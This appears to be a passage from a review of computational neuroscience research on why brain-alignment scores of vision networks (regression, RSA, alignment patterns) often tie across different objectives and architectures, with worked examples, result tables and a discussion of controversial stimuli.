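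The objective may also affect how a network organises its features, even when the overall score stays the same. Yang (2024), in *Brain Decodes Deep Nets*, mapped the features of different networks onto the brain. Networks with the same architecture but different objectives and training data could have similar scores but very different arrangements of layers. CLIP's layers followed the order of the brain's visual areas, while those of networks trained to classify or segment images did not do so consistently.

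In the same study, many networks lost this correspondence when they were made larger and trained on more data, whereas CLIP's improved. This seems to conflict with Raugel and colleagues' finding that larger DINOv3 networks followed the brain's order better. The two studies used different networks and measures, and Yang's networks differed in both objective and data, so the effect of the objective alone is still uncertain.

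Gokce and colleagues found one change of objective that raised the brain-alignment scores of already trained networks. They continued training a vision transformer on ImageNet labels while also training it to predict brain responses. The match improved moderately, and the gains grew with more brain data, without a clear plateau. On one noisy EEG dataset, however, the extra training slightly reduced the match. Training on responses from later visual areas helped more than training on responses from early ones.

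Such a network can't show what task a brain area performs, because its new objective is to imitate the area. But the gains carried over to other datasets and recording methods, so the network had learned more than the quirks of one experiment. The plateau is therefore not a fixed limit of the architecture. Networks trained on object classification, even with many more pictures, evidently fail to learn something that visual cortex represents.

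## What brain-alignment scores can and cannot tell apart

Networks with different objectives, architectures and training images often get nearly the same brain-alignment scores. These similar scores make up much of the evidence that different objectives lead to similar representations, and that training images and scale matter more than the objective. But a score measures only how well one network predicts one set of brain responses, so two networks with the same score can still differ greatly in other ways.

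### How a fitted readout hides differences

An encoding model reweights a network's features separately for every voxel, so it can fit very different networks to the same voxel. Researchers allow this reweighting because they have no reason to expect one unit in a network to correspond to one voxel.

Suppose networks A and B learned different tasks and have ten features each. The features are uncorrelated and vary equally across pictures. The networks share two features, picture contrast and scene openness, and differ in the other eight. In one brain region, half of the voxels respond only to contrast and the other half only to openness.

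1. Fit a regression from A's features to a contrast voxel. With enough pictures, the weight on contrast settles at the right value and the other nine weights go to zero.
2. Do the same with B. Its contrast feature is identical, so its predictions are identical.
3. Repeat this for every voxel in the region. If there is no noise, both networks have an $R^2$ of 1 everywhere.
4. Now fit a regression from A's features to B's. It predicts contrast and openness perfectly and the other eight features not at all, so it explains only 20% of the variance in B.

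RSA fits no weights, but it also gives A and B the same score. The squared distance between two pictures is a sum with one term per feature. For each network, two of the ten terms match the region's distances and the other eight are unrelated to them. Across many pairs of pictures, each network's distances therefore correlate with the region's at $\sqrt{2/10}$, or 0.45. Only comparing the two networks directly shows how different they are.

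A third network, C, has the same features as B, but contrast and openness vary half as much in C.

| Network | Regression score for the region | RSA score for the region | RSA similarity to network A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

The regression doubles the weights on C's two low-amplitude features, so its predictions stay the same. RSA can't reweight features, so C's RSA score falls.

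Predicting A's features from the region's voxels would also show what the regression misses. The voxels explain only 20% of the variance in A's features, although A's features explain all of the variance in the voxels. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* gives this asymmetry as a reason not to confuse a model's predictive accuracy with its similarity to the brain.

Noise in real data makes ties more likely. If A had a third feature that explained an extra 5% of the explainable variance, and the noise ceiling on $R^2$ were 0.2, A's lead would be 0.01, which differences between people could easily hide. Variance partitioning would show that A and B explain the same part of the response, but it wouldn't reveal the eight features that the region doesn't use. A may need those features for its task, so a tie would be evidence about what the two tasks have in common.

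### Easy features that dominate the comparison

The example assumes that the shared features are as prominent as the others. In trained networks, they may be far more prominent. *Representation Biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers knew exactly what each network computed. Small networks received 32 binary inputs and gave two yes-or-no answers. The easy answer repeated one input, and the hard answer was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd.

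The networks learned to give both answers correctly for new inputs, but the easy answer explained more than half of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard answer explained about 5%. Under representational similarity analysis (RSA), a network trained on both tasks looked very similar to one trained only on the easy task and very different from one trained only on the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task didn't look particularly similar even to one another.

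Lampinen and colleagues give two main reasons. Networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first account for more of the activity. Networks can also compute a complicated feature in several ways that are not linear transformations of one another, so two networks can solve the same hard problem with different patterns of activity.

One suggestion is that different architectures match the brain about equally well because the simplest features, which any objective would teach a network, may dominate all of them. If so, the networks do converge, but only on what is easy to learn, and task-specific features lie in weaker signals that barely affect the usual scores. The experiments behind this suggestion used very small networks and artificial tasks, although Lampinen and colleagues report similar biases toward simple features in convolutional networks and transformers.

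Chen and Bonner's shared dimensions only partly fit this account, because their link with the brain weakened but did not disappear after a correction for variance.

### Rankings that change with the measure

Measures that ignore different things may rank the same networks differently. Höfling and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found this, *How aligned are different alignment metrics?* and one by Soni and colleagues, who concluded that the choice of measure profoundly affects judgments of how well networks match the brain. An ordering of tasks from one measure may therefore not hold for another.

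Researchers have several stricter alternatives to regression:

| Measure | How it may adjust one system to match the other |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | Any weighted mixture of features, chosen separately for each voxel |
| Procrustes alignment | A rotation or reflection of all the features together |
| Soft matching | Pairing individual units, with fractional pairings allowed |
| RSA | No fitting, since it compares distances between stimuli |

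*Measuring the Measures* (2025) tested how well similarity measures separate families of vision models. Among those that fit a mapping, soft matching separated the families best, followed by Procrustes alignment and then linear regression, so stricter mappings were better at detecting differences between networks. RSA also separated the families well. But these differences may not matter to the brain, so the measure that separates families best is not necessarily the best measure of brain alignment.

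Another way to judge a measure is to check whether networks that score as similar also behave similarly. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) tested eight common measures this way on 19 vision models and found that linear predictivity matched similarity in behaviour only moderately well.

*Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* directly adjusts artificial responses to make them more similar to neural recordings. These responses could reach high scores without encoding task-relevant information in the way the recordings did. The problem was worst for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, but it also occurred with some forms of cross-validated ridge regression. No single threshold marked a good score, because the value depended on both the measure and the dataset. The artificial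 responses did not come from a trained network, so the result does not show how often trained networks reach high scores without matching how the brain encodes this information.

Other researchers have tested whether scores can identify a model known to be correct. They generate artificial data from one model, fit all the candidates to these data, and check whether the original model scores highest. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025), which studies predictions of people's judgements, reports that the best-fitting model isn't always the one that generated the data when linear weights are fitted for each candidate. The paper also discusses a test of this kind by Han and colleagues, in which different comparison methods gave conflicting answers.

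Two papers give similar warnings about particular brain areas. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) ran a controlled experiment on the IT recordings used by Brain-Score, a public ranking of networks, and concluded that predicting IT well is not a good measure of alignment with it. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the most predictive models did not match key properties of the neural circuit they were meant to explain.

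### Similar scores from differently arranged layers

Two networks may also get the same score from different layers. Yang compared vision transformers of the same basic design, using responses from three participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset. The encoding model learned a weight for each layer at each voxel, and these weights show which layers are most useful for predicting responses in each part of the brain.

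Yang summarised the result in one number, the hierarchy slope, which measures how the preferred depth changes across four levels of visual cortex. Yang placed the levels on a scale from 0 to 1, with V1 first, then V2 and V3 together, then OPA, and finally the extrastriate body area. A slope of 1 would mean that V1 matches the first layer and the body area the last, while a slope of 0 would mean that all four levels have the same preferred depth. The table gives the results for networks with 12 layers.

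| Network | Objective | Training images | Average $R^2$ | Hierarchy slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Match pictures with captions | 140 million | 0.131 | 0.50 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 142 million | 0.128 | 0.41 |
| MAE | Fill in hidden parts of a picture | ImageNet | 0.128 | 0.32 |
| MoCo v3 | Tell pictures apart | ImageNet | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Classifier | Name objects | ImageNet | 0.121 | 0.39 |
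| SAM | Segment pictures | A segmentation dataset | 0.111 | 0.15 |

The scores of the first four networks differ by 0.004, while their slopes range from 0.32 to 0.50. The gap in slopes is wider among larger networks. The largest MAE and the large CLIP both scored 0.132, but their slopes were 0.20 and 0.53. Networks with equal scores can therefore map onto the brain in very different ways.

It is less clear that the objective causes this. Three networks in the table learned from ImageNet, so they differ only in objective, and their slopes are close together (0.32, 0.33 and 0.39). CLIP and SAM, which have the most extreme slopes, differ from these three in both training images and objective. But the slope is a coarse summary, and the late layers of the ImageNet networks did differ. The classifier's last layer best matched an area in the middle of the visual system, while MAE's last layer was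 not the best match for any area. This agrees with the evidence from Taskonomy and from language models that the objective affects late layers most.

Equal scores also didn't predict how much alignment the networks would keep when Yang fine-tuned them on small sets of images. MAE and DINOv2 both started at 0.128, but after fine-tuning on satellite photographs, MAE's score fell to 0.113 and DINOv2's to 0.082.

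### Forty-seven models and ten people watching videos

Höfling and colleagues measured how common ties are by comparing 47 vision models with fMRI responses from ten people who watched three-second video clips. The models included the Taskonomy networks (26 by their count, but 25 in their results), image classifiers, self-supervised networks, CLIP, networks trained on videos, and VGGT, a transformer trained to estimate the 3D structure of a scene from several views.

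Each person saw 1,000 clips three times and another 102 clips ten times. For each model and each of 19 visual regions, the researchers used the 1,000 clips to choose the best layer and fit the ridge regressions, then scored the model on the other 102. They also scored every model by RSA. Image models processed each frame separately, and the researchers averaged the features of all models over time.

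A model counted as tied with the best one if its average score fell within the best model's 95% confidence interval, estimated by repeatedly resampling the ten people. Most regions had several tied models.

The researchers then divided the scores by how well one person's responses in a region predict another person's in the same region. The table shows some of the results for linear predictivity, where 1 means that the model predicts a person's brain responses as well as another person's brain does.

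| Region | V-JEPA 2 (predicts hidden parts of videos) | CLIP (captions) | VGGT (3D structure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V8 (ventral) | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| LO1 (side of the brain) | 1.19 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Fusiform face complex | 0.81 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| MT (motion) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.75 |

VGGT, which is trained on 3D structure, predicts responses in the face complex as well as CLIP, which is trained on captions. A researcher who tested only VGGT might conclude that the area represents 3D shape, while one who tested only CLIP might conclude that it represents meaning. The comparison shows that a high score is compatible with either objective, but it doesn't show that the objectives are equivalent, because the networks also differ in architecture and training images.

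Under linear predictivity, the best models matched or exceeded the agreement between brains in almost every region. No model reached that level under RSA. The largest V-JEPA 2 model came closest, scoring 0.86 in V6, a dorsal region, but only 0.30 in the face complex.

A linear predictivity score above 1 means less than it seems to, because the standard is how well one person's brain predicts another's. Measured brain responses are noisy, whereas a network's features contain no measurement noise. When Höfling and colleagues instead predicted each person's responses from the average of the other nine, the standard was substantially higher, and they suggest that it may be a more meaningful target.

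The tie rule also makes it easy for two models to count as tied. Some people's scans are clearer than others', which raises or lowers every model's score for that person and widens the confidence intervals. Testing the difference between two models within each person would cancel this variation and would probably find fewer ties.

### What the Taskonomy networks' scores show

As a group, the Taskonomy networks scored below all the other models, though less consistently than Höfling and colleagues state. Under linear predictivity, the Taskonomy network trained on object classification scored at least as high as TimeSformer, a video network, in all 19 regions. By RSA, the 2D edge network matched V1 as well as an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did.

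Their results also bear on the disagreement about early visual areas between Wang and colleagues, who used regression, and Dwivedi and colleagues, who used RSA. Höfling and colleagues used both measures on the same people, clips and networks, and the ranking in V1 reversed:

| Taskonomy network | RSA score in V1 | Regression score ($R^2$) in V1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2D edge detection | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Object classification | 0.06 | 0.10 |

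The choice of measure therefore probably explains much of the earlier disagreement, just as it separates networks B and C in the worked example.

The evidence for 3D tasks in dorsal areas held up less well. In V3A, V3B and IPS1, a classification network scored at least as high as every 3D network on both measures. But all these scores were low, and people watching clips of events may rely less on scene layout than people looking at photographs of rooms.

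### Alignment patterns

Höfling and colleagues then proposed a further requirement to separate the tied models. A region of the brain resembles some regions more than others, and a network that models the region should reproduce these relationships. They call the set of relationships an alignment pattern:

$$\text{pattern}(x) = \big(m(x, r_1),\; m(x, r_2),\; \ldots,\; m(x, r_N)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the predictor, $r_1$ to $r_N$ are the $N$ regions of one person's brain, and $m$ is any alignment measure, such as RSA. The pattern lists how well the predictor, which can be another person's V1 or a network layer, matches each region. The alignment pattern similarity is the Pearson correlation between the V1's pattern and the layer's pattern.

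Suppose that one person's V1 matches another person's V1, V4 and face complex with scores of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. Two networks both match V1 at 0.40. The first network matches V4 at 0.25 and the face complex at 0.10, so its three scores correlate at 0.99 with those of the person's V1. The second matches V4 at 0.45 and the face complex at 0.50. Its scores correlate at −0.99 with those of the person's V1 because it matches the later areas better than V1. The second network predicts V1 as well as the first, but it is a poor model of what makes V1 different from other areas.

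The brain patterns were similar across people, with one person's pattern correlating with the average for the others at 0.68 to 0.91 under RSA, depending on the region. The researchers also compared the patterns with the density of nerve fibres between regions, estimated from scans of 1,065 other people. The two agreed better than chance in six of the 19 regions, including V1, V2 and V3, which is some independent evidence that the patterns reflect how the brain is organised.

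No model reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. Models with tied scores had clearly different patterns, and the model with the best score often didn't reproduce the patterns best. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to tie with the best one on both measures, few candidates were left for most regions.

The V-JEPA 2 models had the highest overall scores, but they failed the double requirement for most regions because their patterns were unlike the brain's. Höfling and colleagues argue that features become more complex along the visual system, so a good model of V1 shouldn't linearly predict higher areas well. But under linear predictivity, the V-JEPA 2 models matched V1 and higher areas about equally well. A layer that contains features of many levels of complexity will predict many areas, so it is useful for prediction but a poor model of any one area.

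This weakens the argument of Tang and colleagues that one predictive objective accounts for both streams, because the argument relied on V-JEPA's success at linear prediction. It doesn't refute the argument, because Höfling and colleagues chose the layer with the best score for each region, and another layer of the same network might have had a better pattern. The test also treats a network layer as the counterpart of a brain region, although a transformer may combine in one layer what the brain does in separate areas, or spread it over several layers.

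The analysis also doesn't show which tasks produce the most brain-like patterns. Höfling and colleagues plot the Taskonomy networks as points without identifying their tasks, and most of these networks score too low to count as tied with the best model. A correlation between patterns ignores their overall level, so a network could have a good pattern and still explain almost nothing. Höfling and colleagues therefore required both a good pattern and a high overall level.

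### Agreement between brains as the standard

Researchers who defend linear measures reply that a measure can be too strict. V4 neurons don't correspond one to one between two monkeys, although the area presumably does the same job in both. If a measure rates one monkey's V4 as a bad model of another's, they argue, it must be too strict for judging networks.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) uses agreement between brains as the standard. As Höfling and colleagues describe the criterion, a model passes if, under the chosen measure, its representations differ from a brain's no more than brains differ from one another. This gives any measure a meaningful target, which is useful because no fixed score counts as good.

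*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) chooses its measure by looking for the narrowest kind of mapping that still predicts one animal's responses in a brain area from another animal's responses in the same area. A good mapping should also be specific, meaning that it shouldn't make different areas look alike. The paper reports mappings that are both accurate and highly specific, so researchers may not have to give up one for the other.

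Other evidence supports measures that compare responses directly. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues evaluated similarity measures by how well they reflect the anatomy of the cortex. They found that first-order measures, which relate the responses themselves rather than the distances between them as RSA does, best captured alignment that was consistent across people. Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis of shared dimensions using a one-to-one mapping with no reweighting. The dimensions that many networks shared were still the most like the brain, so their conclusion doesn't depend on the flexibility of regression.

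*Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* found that networks that predict the brain better also predict one another's features better. Networks with high scores may therefore be more alike than the worked example implies. But the paper reduced each network's features to their 300 main components and used the same ridge regression for both comparisons, so both results may reflect the same prominent features.

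Yamins and Nayebi reply with a proof that if a single linear map turns one network's activity exactly into another's, versions of RSA and CKA that remove differences in scale and redundant copies of features also give a perfect score. These scores approach perfect as the fit of the linear map does. Loose and strict measures therefore agree when two systems are almost identical, but they needn't agree when the systems differ more. Ridge regression is more flexible than RSA and CKA because it can compensate for differences that still affect their scores.

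Present scores are far from perfect, so the theorem gives little reassurance about them. Höfling and colleagues observe that a network can be poorly aligned with the brain in many ways but strongly aligned in only a few. Equal scores are therefore much weaker evidence that two networks are similar when both explain a small part of the response than when both score near the top of the scale.

Lampinen and colleagues question whether agreement between brains is a good standard for models. Two brains may compute the same difficult feature in ways that no linear map can relate. Agreement between them would reflect only what they represent in compatible ways, so a model could match it without computing the difficult feature. Among the small networks they tested, for example, those trained on several easy tasks resembled those trained on several hard tasks more than the hard-task networks resembled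 one another, although the easy-task networks couldn't do the hard tasks. Lampinen and colleagues don't expect a stricter measure alone to solve this, and recommend testing whether the features that researchers identify cause the system's behaviour.

### Stimuli on which models disagree

Another remedy is to use different pictures. Lescroart and colleagues proposed choosing photographs in which competing features vary independently. A more direct approach is to choose pictures on which the models' predictions differ most.

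Golan and colleagues introduced the idea of controversial stimuli in 2020, as a way to set neural networks against one another as models of human cognition. Applied to encoding models, the method would work like this:

1. Fit an encoding model to each network with ordinary photographs.
2. Use both models to predict responses to a large pool of new pictures.
3. Select the pictures for which the predictions differ most.
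4. Show these pictures to the same people and check, without refitting, which model predicts their responses better.

Choosing pictures on which the models disagree can greatly reduce the number of responses needed. Suppose two models' predictions for a voxel typically differ by $\Delta$ and the noise in one response has a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Separating the models by two standard errors then takes about $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ responses. That is 400 responses if the predictions differ by a tenth of $\sigma$, but 16 if the researcher finds pictures for which they differ by half of $\sigma$. Step 4 matters too, because refitting the regression on the new pictures could hide the difference again.

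The method can't separate networks like A and B, whose encoding models make identical predictions for every picture because the region uses only what the two networks share. The pictures that best separate other networks may also look strange, and Lescroart and colleagues warned that responses to unnatural images may not predict responses to natural scenes. Choosing real photographs from a large pool avoids some of this problem, but the networks' predictions then differ less.

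Wang, Dwivedi, Cadena, Höfling and their colleagues all tested Taskonomy networks on pictures or clips that they had not chosen to make the networks' predictions differ. *A 2D Gabor-wavelet baseline model out-performs a 3D surface model* has come closest to such a test so far. It compared hand-built models on stimuli that separated 2D and 3D features better, and the 3D model no longer had an advantage. The 3D networks' advantage in those areas on ordinary photographs of rooms might depend just as much on the choice of pictures.
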